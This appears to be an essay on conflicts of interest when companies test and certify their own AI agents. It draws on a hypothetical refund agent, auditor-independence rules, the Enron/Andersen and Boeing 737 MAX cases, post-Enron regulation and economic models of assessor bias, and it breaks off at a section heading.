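# Conflicts of interest when AI deployers evaluate and certify their own agents

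## Self-review and the assessment of AI agents

An assessor has a conflict of interest when it gains from a favourable verdict or helped to make the thing it judges. Companies that deploy AI agents often have this conflict because they test the agents themselves or use a firm that helped build them. Financial auditors have faced it for decades. A company chooses and pays the accountants who check its books, and the same accountants have often sold it advice too, as Arthur Andersen did to the energy company Enron. Researchers have studied these conflicts closely in auditing, but far less in the assessment of AI agents. How well the accounting findings carry over depends on whether the bias comes from the assessor's income from the client or from the assessor's own part in the work.

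### A refund agent

A hypothetical retailer lets an AI agent handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the request against the refund policy, and grants or refuses the refund. The retailer rents the underlying model from an AI company. A consultancy set up safeguards that limit the refunds the agent can grant alone to £100, send larger claims to a human, and log every payment. The retailer's own team wrote the tests, a few hundred sample conversations with the right answer noted for each, and the agent passed. The retailer's insurer now wants some assurance that the agent will not pay fraudulent claims, and the consultancy that set up the safeguards offers to certify the agent.

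The certificate can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose the consultants set the limit assuming that a fraudster would try one large claim. A customer who files thirty claims of £90 stays under the limit every time and collects £2,700. If the same consultants write the certification tests, they will probably test large claims, and the agent will pass.

### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or changing files. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use, here the retailer. The developer is the company that trained the model, and one company can be both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside audits for the leading AI developers. They also count as a developer any company that significantly extends a model's capabilities, for instance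 by adding tool use. Their proposal does not cover companies that only deploy other people's systems.

Deployers usually depend on someone else's model. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) run on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Any certificate for the refund agent therefore depends partly on work that neither the retailer nor the consultancy did.

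An assessor is whoever tests, audits or certifies an agent, inside or outside the company. Several activities come under that heading, and the definitions that Brundage and colleagues give help to separate them:

- Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system. Running the sample conversations and counting the wrong refunds is an evaluation.
- Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as the retailer's claim that a human sees every refund above £100.
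- An audit is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard.

Certification is a formal statement, relied on by others, that an agent or a company meets a stated standard. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, a notice from the British standards body, groups testing, verification and certification under "conformity assessment", the general name for showing whether a thing meets specified requirements. The assessor may be a first party, who supplies the thing, a second party, who is a customer or user of it, or a third party, who has neither role.

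### Four distances from the agent

The consultancy is not clearly any of those three parties, because it is a separate company but built part of what it offers to certify. A finer scale measures how closely the assessor is involved with the agent and how much it depends on the deployer's money.

The retailer's own team is closest to the agent. It knows the refund policy, can read every log, and answers to managers who want the agent in service. A supplier or consultant that helped build the agent is the next closest. The insurer could easily mistake the consultancy's certificate for an independent assessment, although the consultants would be judging a spending limit they set themselves, and the retailer would be paying them to do it.

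An outside assessor that the deployer chooses and pays does not have to judge its own work. Company audits generally work this way. But the assessor wants the deployer to hire it again. Banning payment by results does not remove the incentive to report favourably because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an assessor might still believe that future work or continued access to the system depends on it.

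An assessor is most independent when someone other than the retailer chooses or pays it. The payer could be an insurer, a regulator, a fund financed by an industry-wide levy, or the business customers who rely on the system. Brundage and colleagues list all of these options but don't yet recommend any, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The retailer would still control access to its logs and test environment unless a law or contract required it to open them.

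### Auditors and independence

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. An outside auditor then gathers evidence about them by inspecting records, confirming balances with banks and testing the company's internal controls. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material error, meaning error large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves, and the refund agent's insurer is in much the same position. An auditor may also sell non-audit services to a company it audits, such as consulting, tax advice or computer systems.

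The accounting profession's rules on independence are in the *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) released the current edition on 7 October 2025 (IESBA, *Now Available*, 2025). The accountancy body ACCA has adopted that text for its members in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

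The code divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, which accounting researchers usually call independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion unaffected by anything that compromises professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the assessor had lost its integrity, objectivity or scepticism. An assessor can have one without the other. The consultancy might test its own safeguards rigorously, but the insurer would have no way to know. An assessor with no visible tie to the retailer might still be careless or privately eager to please. Standard-setters outside accounting share this concern. ISO (2020) added "impartiality" and "independence", among other terms, to its revised vocabulary for conformity assessment.

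### Five threats

IESBA sorts the dangers to independence into five categories. The examples on the right apply them to the refund agent.

| Threat | Meaning in the code | Refund-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The assessor does not properly evaluate an earlier judgment or piece of work, its own or a colleague's, on which the new judgment relies | The consultancy tests whether its own £100 limit stops fraud |
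| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the assessor's judgment or behaviour | An outside assessor hopes to certify the retailer's next five agents and softens its report on this one |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic, or too accepting of the client's work | A tester who has known the retailer's engineers for years takes their word that a fault is rare |
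| Advocacy | The assessor promotes the client's position until its objectivity suffers | An assessor lobbies on the retailer's behalf for looser rules on automated refunds, then certifies the agent |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively | The retailer hints that it will replace an assessor whose report delays the launch |

One circumstance can create several threats. The consultancy's offer creates at least two, because the consultancy would be both judging its own work and doing so for a customer it wants to keep.

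The definition of self-review covers work by anyone in the assessor's firm or employing organisation, so the consultancy does not avoid the threat by sending people from another department. In one of the code's examples, which is very close to the refund case, an accountant implements a client's financial systems and then issues an assurance report on how effectively they operate. IESBA also says that a self-review threat might arise wherever a firm's own knowledge, expertise or judgment went into the design of a technology.

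How strictly the code treats the threat depends on the type of engagement. An auditor of a public interest entity, a category that includes listed companies, may not sell it any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit, because IESBA holds that no safeguard can reduce that threat to an acceptable level. A service might create the threat if its results will feed into the accounting records, the controls over financial reporting or the financial statements, and the audit team will evaluate or rely on the firm's own earlier work. Refunds reduce a retailer's revenue, so the auditor of a listed retailer would have good reason to refuse to build the refund agent's safeguards.

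A certificate for the agent alone resembles what the code treats as other assurance work, such as a report on a company's internal controls or its compliance with a law, where the rules are less strict. The code gives as an example of self-review a firm that designs a client's IT controls and then gives assurance on a report about them, but it does not ban this outright. The firm may try safeguards, such as using separate staff for the two jobs or bringing in a reviewer who took no part in the design. If no safeguard is good enough, the firm must change the consulting job, end it, or give up the assurance. Even with safeguards, a firm may not take on management's responsibility for the thing it assesses, which includes responsibility for designing and maintaining internal controls. These rules bind only professional accountants, so they do not apply to a technology consultancy that employs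 none.

### Self-review and self-interest

Most statistical research on auditor independence uses fees, because companies publish them. A common measure is the fee ratio:

fee ratio = non-audit fees ÷ all fees that the client pays the auditor

Suppose a firm earns £100,000 for certifying the refund agent and £300,000 for other work for the same retailer. The ratio of other fees to total fees is 0.75. The firm is reviewing its own work if it was paid the £300,000 to design the agent's safeguards, but not if it was paid to advise on warehouse leases. The ratio and the financial temptation to keep the client happy are the same in both cases. A study that relates fee ratios to audit quality therefore measures mostly self-interest, with an unknown amount of self-review mixed in.

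When the retailer certifies its own agent, no fee changes hands, so the ratio is undefined and there is no client to lose. The people who vouch for the agent belong to the organisation that configured it, set its policy and wrote its tests. As far as fee studies can observe, this is pure self-review.

The retailer has a stake in the answer, since the agent saves it money. Brundage and colleagues describe the equivalent inside AI developers as a structural conflict of interest, in which commercial aims put pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. The retailer's stake comes from owning the product, so a cap on an outside assessor's fees would not reduce it. A rule that companies must change their audit firm every few years would not help either, because there is no outside firm to replace. Evidence that consulting fees do little harm to audits would therefore not justify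 letting a deployer certify itself, and evidence that they do great harm would count most directly against assessors whom the deployer pays, bearing on self-certification only by analogy.

### Why deployers must test, and who may vouch

In-house testing still has advantages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for evaluation and release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its setting and the range of things it can do. It also explains that agents are hard to validate because they work in open-ended environments, their connections to other tools give attackers new ways in, and unexpected behaviour can emerge over many steps or between several agents. The retailer's staff know which products attract fraud and where the order database is inaccurate. They can also retest whenever something changes, which matters because Brundage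 and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

A company can give its testers some independence from its product teams without hiring outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department that examines the company's risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. The department would have unrestricted access to internal information, so it could check more deeply and continuously than most outsiders can. Keeping the work in-house also exposes fewer secrets. However, Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that an in-house team may raise more doubts about its independence than a fully outsourced one.

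Researchers disagree about whether such a department can reassure outsiders. Gomez and colleagues argue that internal audit can give regulators, as well as boards, more confidence in a company's controls. Brundage and colleagues think it is not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. They argue that a company's statements about its own system draw on inside access but lack the credibility of a disinterested source, while outsiders may have no conflicts of interest but lack the access they need to judge the risk. Outsiders who do have access can find problems, as when testers from the British and American government institutes identified safety problems before some model releases, which the developers then fixed.

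The accountants' code is closer to Brundage and colleagues here. It defines the purpose of assurance as raising the confidence of "the intended users other than the responsible party", and requires the firm that gives it to be independent of that party. By this definition, the retailer can learn a great deal from its own tests, but it cannot turn them into assurance for the insurer by signing them itself. An outside signature is not enough by itself either. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* presents outside assurance as an addition to internal evaluation, and warns that even rigorous work falls short if people doubt the assurer's impartiality, competence or professionalism. The insurer can sensibly ask for the retailer's logs and test results and still want someone other than the retailer or its consultancy to sign the conclusion.

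## Enron, Boeing and the rules on separation

Enron's investors relied on Arthur Andersen's audits, and passengers on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a certificate based partly on findings by Boeing's own employees. Official inquiries into both failures recorded what the assessors knew, who paid them and what pressure they faced. After Enron, the United States and later the European Union restricted the other work auditors may do for companies they audit.

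### Andersen's work for Enron

Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Consulting therefore made up about 52% of the fees. In February 2001 Andersen's partners estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, Fox News (2015) reported.

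Andersen also did extensive internal auditing for Enron, work that companies often give to their own staff. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee of Enron's board, saw a significant benefit in having Andersen involved day to day and helping design the most complex transactions from the start. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told the subcommittee that the integrated audit was a "terrible idea". He and the other expert witnesses objected that it let the auditor audit its own work.

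### The Raptors

Much of the disputed accounting concerned separate entities that Enron used to keep assets, debts and losses off its own books. The most damaging were four deals called the Raptors, which began in mid-2000. As the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes them, they worked like this:

1. Enron arranged a new entity, and an investment fund called LJM2 put $30 million into it. Enron's own finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran LJM2. Enron counted the money as independent outside capital, which it needed in order to treat the entity as separate, and Andersen agreed. Yet Enron had assured LJM2 that it would get its $30 million back within six months, plus $10 million.
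2. Enron pledged its own shares, or contracts to buy them, so that the entity looked able to pay its debts.
3. The entity promised to cover falls in the value of some of Enron's investments. Enron then offset its losses with that promise, and in one year kept almost $1 billion of losses out of its reported results.

The promise had value only while Enron's share price stayed high. The investments and the shares fell together, so the entities had little left except claims on Enron's own stock.

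Andersen advised on the Raptors at every stage and billed about $1.3 million for the work. In September 2001 it concluded that an accounting method it had advocated broke accounting rules. The next month Enron cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion to correct the error. Investors sold, a merger failed, and Enron was bankrupt within seven weeks.

Andersen's partners had doubts long before that. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, wrote in his notes for a February 1999 briefing that many of the company's practices "push limits". A colleague in the firm's professional standards group wrote "Conflicts galore" about Fastow's plan to run such a fund. Duncan replied that he agreed, but asked only that Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board approve it. Andersen put Enron in its highest risk category in 1999 and 2000, yet it gave the company a clean opinion every year. Fourteen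 senior partners discussed Fastow's conflicts in February 2001 and decided to keep the client. The following month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his oversight role on the account. The accountants' code calls this kind of pressure an intimidation threat.

Enron's directors share the blame. Andersen warned their audit committee about high-risk accounting once or twice a year from 1999 to 2001, and the Senate subcommittee found that no director objected or asked for a second opinion. The board's own special investigation concluded that Andersen, too, had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. C.E. Andrews, an Andersen managing partner, dismissed the investigation as "nothing more than a self-review", according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). His criticism had some merit, because one member of the investigating committee had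 chaired the board's finance committee. The Senate inquiry, which had no such tie to Enron, also faulted Andersen, concluding that it had lacked independence.

### Andersen's end

Andersen did not survive, but the criminal case against it concerned shredded documents and did not decide whether consulting had corrupted the audit. Brickey (2003) gives the sequence in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*. The SEC opened an inquiry into Enron on 17 October 2001, and six days later the audit team in Houston began destroying Enron papers on a large scale. The shredding stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed the firm. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August the firm had closed its public audit practice, and its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction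 in May 2005 because the jury instructions had not required consciousness of wrongdoing (Congressional Research Service, *Jury Instructions*, 2005).

Andersen had failed before Enron. In June 2001 the firm paid $7 million, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, to settle SEC charges over its audits of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management. The SEC had found that Andersen knowingly or recklessly issued misleading audit reports on the company from 1992 to 1997. Brickey adds that Andersen had already promoted one of the partners the SEC suspended and put him in charge of managing the firm's own risks.

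### Whether consulting was to blame

In 2005, the accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Jere Francis rejected the common view that consulting had compromised the Enron audit. They accepted that the fees were large, but wrote that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that consulting fees and services were a source of Andersen's problems there. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, quotes that passage and adds a related objection. If the danger is that an auditor depends on a client's money, the total fee should matter, regardless of how much comes from consulting. Without any consulting work, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year from Enron to lose.

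This argument is persuasive about fees but weaker about services. The Senate record documents in detail how Andersen's auditors had to judge structures their own firm had helped to design. The Raptor advice earned Andersen little compared with the $52 million total, so the self-review threat would have been almost as serious if the firm had given the advice for free. But the record doesn't establish that the threat changed the audit opinion. The partners may have feared losing the audit fee, been reluctant to contradict colleagues, or believed the accounting was defensible. Andersen told Congress it had made "honest errors", according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001).

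### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

Boeing is a closer parallel to a deployer that certifies its own agent, because the assessors were on the manufacturer's payroll. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, may delegate certification work to an approved company under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company forms a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. For a new version of an airliner, the process runs roughly as follows:

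1. Boeing applies for an amended type certificate, which approves the changed design, and proposes how it will show that each part meets the safety rules.
2. The FAA decides which of those findings its own engineers will make and which it will leave to the ODA unit.
3. Boeing's engineers design and test the part. Members of the ODA unit, who are also Boeing employees, then review the results and decide whether the part complies.
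4. The FAA issues the type certificate, relying on the unit's findings where it has delegated them.
5. Every finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, confirming that it is safe to operate. The FAA can issue this itself or let the unit do so.

The unit has more formal independence than the retailer's test team in the refund example. Its members represent a government agency, which can take their powers away. Nobody outside the retailer appoints its testers or checks their work.

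### The 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled in some situations, so Boeing added flight software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate by automatically pushing the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

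The harshest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. It blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to police. The committee's five main themes, listed in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), include production pressure and the conflicts of interest of Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

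The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of those employees, in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also learned that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Several employees with delegated authority knew of this. They had access that outside assessors often lack, but the FAA was still not told.

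The Department of Transportation OIG, the watchdog that oversees the FAA, reached a more measured conclusion in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It attributed this to poor communication and weak guidance on adding new technology to old models. It also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent. The inquiry did not measure how much this conflict of interest contributed compared with the other causes.

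A manufacturer can still influence tests that a regulator runs. When the FAA retested the aircraft before its return to service, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority in 2026

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the conditions:

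- The FAA must approve each new member of a large manufacturer's ODA unit and assign advisers whom members can consult directly.
- Supervisors at the manufacturer who interfere with a member's work for the FAA are personally liable to civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's command.
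- The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features.

The act also set up an expert panel to review how manufacturers used their delegated powers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder but had not ruled it out, particularly through pay and layoff rankings. A deployer's in-house testers are open to the same pressures, even if they report to the board.

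Boeing's authority has since grown again. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA, which covers engineering approvals, inspections and repair approvals, for three years (AVweb, *FAA Extends Boeing's Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*). From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA did the checks, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume certifying every 737 MAX and 787. FAA inspectors continue to oversee the factories.

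The alternating weeks allowed an unusually direct comparison between self-certification and outside certification, and the result favours Boeing. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare the results. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, which inspectors check against an approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so a correctly built 737 MAX would have passed. The equivalent for an AI agent would be checking that the retailer had installed the £100 refund limit correctly without checking whether the limit stops fraud.

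Government certification did not catch every production fault either. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, although the FAA had been issuing all the certificates for that model for more than four years. The FAA then capped production at 38 737 MAX jets a month, and the cap had risen to 47 by summer 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

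### American rules after Enron

In June 2000, before Enron collapsed, the SEC proposed banning auditors from selling a list of consulting services, including designing financial systems and taking over internal audits. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues recount in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that the big accounting firms lobbied against the plan and gave more money to the political parties, and that members of Congress pressed the SEC to weaken it. The compromise let auditors keep selling consulting but required companies to publish the fees, which is why researchers have so much fee data.

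Congress went further in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Section 201 bars the auditor of a listed company from selling that company:

- bookkeeping and other work on its accounting records or financial statements
- design or installation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- internal audit work
- management functions or human resources services
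- services as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or investment banker
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

A ninth item covers anything else that a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), decides to ban. Most of the items are meant to stop auditors from reviewing their own work. Lawmakers drew on a study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson that linked high consulting fees to more flattering accounts. The legal scholar Romano (2004) argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that the wider research did not support the ban.

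Other sections cover the relationship between auditor and client. A committee of independent directors must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor, and must approve in advance any permitted non-audit service, with an exception for minor work. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit may serve for no more than five years in a row. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or other senior accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the past year. The company still pays for its audit, but the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose the auditor.

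The PCAOB ended the profession's self-regulation of listed-company audits. It sets auditing standards and can punish firms. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects those with fewer at least every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of its work, so its inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect for repeat business. No comparable body inspects the assessors of AI agents under these laws.

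Audit firms could still do tax work for their audit clients if the client's audit committee approved it. The PCAOB narrowed that permission with rules it adopted in 2005 and the SEC approved in 2006. Under these rules, an audit firm may not charge an audit client a fee that depends on the outcome of the work, promote aggressive tax-avoidance schemes to the client, or do personal tax work for executives who oversee the client's financial reporting. It may still prepare ordinary tax returns and give ordinary tax advice.

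Moore and colleagues thought the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's independence rules did more to make auditors look independent than to make them independent. They noted that the rotation rule changes the partner but not the firm, that the list of banned services omits tax work, and that the PCAOB may grant exemptions. Three weeks before the act became law, the Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron recommended barring auditors from all consulting for companies they audit. Congress banned only the listed services and set no cap on fees for the rest. It also ordered a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms, rather than requiring them to do so. The PCAOB reopened that question in 2011 but dropped the idea after the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule.

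### The European Union's rules

The EU adopted two of the measures the US had turned down. Its Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in June 2016, requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm periodically and caps what they may pay that firm for non-audit work. The European Commission had wanted the largest firms to give up consulting altogether.

| Subject | United States | European Union |
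|---|---|---|
| Banned services | Eight named kinds, plus any the PCAOB adds | A longer list that includes most tax work and payroll services |
| Fees for permitted services | No cap | At most 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years |
| Partner rotation | Lead and reviewing partners leave after five years | Key partners leave after seven years and may return after three |
| Firm rotation | None | After 10 years; countries may allow up to 20 with a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |

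Countries may relax the bans on some tax and valuation work if it has little or no effect on the accounts.

The 70% cap compares non-audit fees with audit fees, whereas the fee ratio divides them by total fees. A company at the cap with steady audit fees therefore has a fee ratio of 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.41. If Enron's audit fee had been $25 million every year, the cap would have limited consulting fees in 2000 to $17.5 million, rather than the $27 million Enron paid. The Raptor advice would have fitted easily under that limit, so only a ban on such advice could have kept Andersen from reviewing its own work.

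The regulation also addresses an audit firm's dependence on one client. If a client supplies more than 15% of the firm's total fees for three years running, the audit committee must consider having another auditor review the work, and must later decide whether the firm can stay. Andersen earned roughly $9 billion a year worldwide, so Enron supplied less than 1% of its revenue. A test applied to the whole firm would have missed any dependence in the Houston office, where Enron mattered far more.

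One of the bans closely fits the refund agent's case. An auditor may not design or install a client's internal controls over financial information, or the related technology, during the year it audits or the year before. If a similar rule covered AI agents, the consultancy that set the £100 limit could not certify the agent straight after the job. But it could return later and assess the limit it had set, if that limit was still in use.

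### Inferences from two failures

The Enron and Boeing cases are famous because the failures were so severe, so they are poor guides to how often such conflicts do harm. Many companies bought consulting from their auditors in 2000 without collapsing, and Boeing employees with delegated authority have approved a great deal of work that caused no accident. Investigators who start from a disaster do not count those cases. They also cannot observe the same audit without the consulting, or the same aircraft with independent engineers making the delegated findings.

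The Enron and Boeing records are better evidence of how a conflict can operate than of how large the risk is. At both companies, people close to the work had relevant doubts or test results, and the people who relied on the certificate did not hear of them. That is enough reason for the refund agent's insurer to ask who designed the safeguards, who can remove the tester and whether adverse results must be disclosed. Measuring the risk requires comparing many assessments, or running experiments that vary the conflict while holding the rest of the task fixed.

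## Economic and psychological theories of biased assessment

Researchers explain lenient assessment in two main ways. Economists usually assume that an assessor who finds a fault weighs the income it would lose by reporting the fault against the penalty for hiding it. Psychologists argue that most biased assessors believe their own verdicts. A heavier penalty can therefore deter an assessor who knowingly hides a fault, but it may have little effect on one who thinks the fault is minor.

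### The value of keeping a client

The economic explanation comes mostly from the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo, whose paper *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation* (1981) begins with the cost of getting to know a new client. In the first year, an auditor must learn how the company keeps its books and check the opening figures. A rival would have to bear that cost again, and the company would have to spend time finding and briefing the rival. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its yearly costs without losing the client.

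Auditors compete for new clients by offering a first-year fee below cost, because they expect to earn the loss back in later years. Accountants call this low-balling. *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors* (Arruñada, 1999) compares it to phone companies giving away handsets because they expect to profit from the customer afterwards.

The surplus in the later years is a quasi-rent. Over the whole relationship it may only repay the early discount, but an auditor that loses the client early never collects it, so the client's managers can use dismissal as a threat. Arruñada thinks banning low first-year fees would make things worse, because rivals could no longer offer a cheap first year. Switching would then cost the client more, and the existing auditor would have a larger surplus to protect.

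DeAngelo assumed that auditors learn enough about a client to gain a large cost advantage. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had demonstrated this empirically. Later research gives her argument some indirect support. Aier, Jones and colleagues found that auditors issue more warnings about a client's survival, and more adverse opinions on its internal controls, in their last year with that client. A departing auditor has no future fees from the client to protect. But a harsh opinion can also cause the client to leave, so the finding doesn't establish which came first.

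A study reported by the American Accounting Association looked at companies that shopped around for a more favourable audit opinion. Those that stayed with their auditor were no more likely to have to correct their accounts later than companies that had not shopped around, but those that switched had a worse record. The study's explanation is that a new auditor gives in more easily until it has recovered its start-up costs.

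The quasi-rent makes the auditor responsive to whoever can dismiss it. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2020), in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle*, describe models in which shareholders control the appointment. In these models, the quasi-rent benefits shareholders because an auditor that colludes with managers risks losing it. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez add that in practice shareholders rarely choose the auditor, and at best approve a choice that managers or a board committee has already made.

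### A decision rule

The economic argument reduces to a comparison of two expected losses. A calculating assessor conceals a bad finding if

added chance of dismissal × rent at stake > chance of discovery × cost if discovered

The left side is what the assessor expects to lose by being honest, and the right side is what it expects to lose by concealing. In an example with invented numbers, an outside firm certifying an AI agent for a deployer finds a serious fault.

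- The assessment earns the firm a profit of $0.2m a year.
- The firm may also sell the deployer advisory work for $1.5m a year, which earns it another $0.6m in profit.
- The relationship has four years left. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit of $1 a year for four years is worth $3.17 today.
- Reporting the fault raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points.
- If the firm conceals the fault, there is a 5% chance that someone discovers it. Discovery would cost the firm $10m in damages, fines and lost business.

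Without the advisory work, the rent at stake is $0.2m × 3.17, or about $0.63m. Half of that is $0.32m, less than the $0.5m the firm expects to lose by concealing the fault, so it reports the fault. With the advisory work, the rent at stake is $0.8m × 3.17, or about $2.54m. Half of that is $1.27m, more than the expected loss, so the firm conceals the fault.

| Situation | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from concealing | Choice |
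|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | $0.32m | $0.5m | Report |
| Assessment and advisory work | $1.27m | $0.5m | Conceal |
| Assessment and advisory work, 20% chance of discovery | $1.27m | $2m | Report |
| Assessment only, discovery costs $2m | $0.32m | $0.1m | Conceal |

The third row shows that better enforcement would make honesty the cheaper choice, even with the advisory work, if a regulator rechecked enough certificates to raise the chance of discovery above about 13%. The fourth row shows what could happen if a law gave assessors immunity from most lawsuits. The firm would conceal the fault even though it sells no advice, so banning the advice would not help.

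Something like the case in the fourth row may have happened in auditing. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite the legal scholar John Coffee's view that American audits got worse in the 1990s partly because investors became less likely to sue auditors. Court decisions and a 1995 law had made such suits harder to bring. Moore and colleagues add that the law limited an accounting firm's liability to its own share of the blame.

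The added chance of dismissal also depends on disclosure rules. A listed American company must announce its auditor's departure and disclose any disagreements they had. *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches* implies that the share price reaction depends on the opinion the old auditor had given. Firing a critical auditor can therefore be costly for the company. A deployer could drop a critical assessor without telling anyone, unless a law or contract required disclosure, so assessors of AI agents may have more reason to fear dismissal than auditors do.

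### What consulting teaches the auditor

In the example, advisory work only adds to the temptation. Defenders of consulting reply that it also makes the auditor better at the audit, a benefit accounting researchers call a knowledge spillover. Arruñada notes that an auditor needs largely the same information to evaluate a company's internal controls as to improve them, and the case of an AI agent's safeguards is similar. A firm that does both jobs therefore spends less in total and may notice more.

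According to the meta-analysis *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, Simunic (1984) saw a problem with this defence in *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence*, which is that the firm may keep part of the saving. Suppose the shared knowledge saves $100,000 a year. If competition forces the firm to pass all of it on in lower fees, the firm has nothing extra to lose. If it keeps $60,000, that money becomes part of the rent it would lose on dismissal, which gives the firm more reason to stay silent about faults that the same knowledge helps it find.

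The knowledge spillover may also be smaller than it sounds. Arruñada, who favours letting auditors consult, concedes that it matters less in large firms because separate teams or divisions do the auditing and consulting. He thinks those firms gain more from sharing a brand, training and quality controls. If so, keeping consultants away from the audit team to protect its independence would lose little knowledge, but there would also be much less reason to let the same firm do both jobs.

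In 1988 Beck, Frecka and Solomon proposed that consulting's effect on auditor independence depends on whether the work is regular. According to the meta-analysis, they expected recurring services to produce spillovers and reduce the threat to independence, and one-off services to do the opposite. The decision rule implies the reverse, because advisory profits of $0.6m a year for four years add $1.9m to the rent at stake, while a finished one-off job adds nothing. *Auditee Incentives for Auditor Independence* links the frequency of a service to both spillovers and the financial bond between auditor and client. It predicts that concern about the audit's credibility will influence whether companies buy recurring services. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether regular consulting does more good than harm.

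A finished job can still leave a self-review threat, as it would for the consultancy that set the refund agent's limit.

### Reputation across many clients

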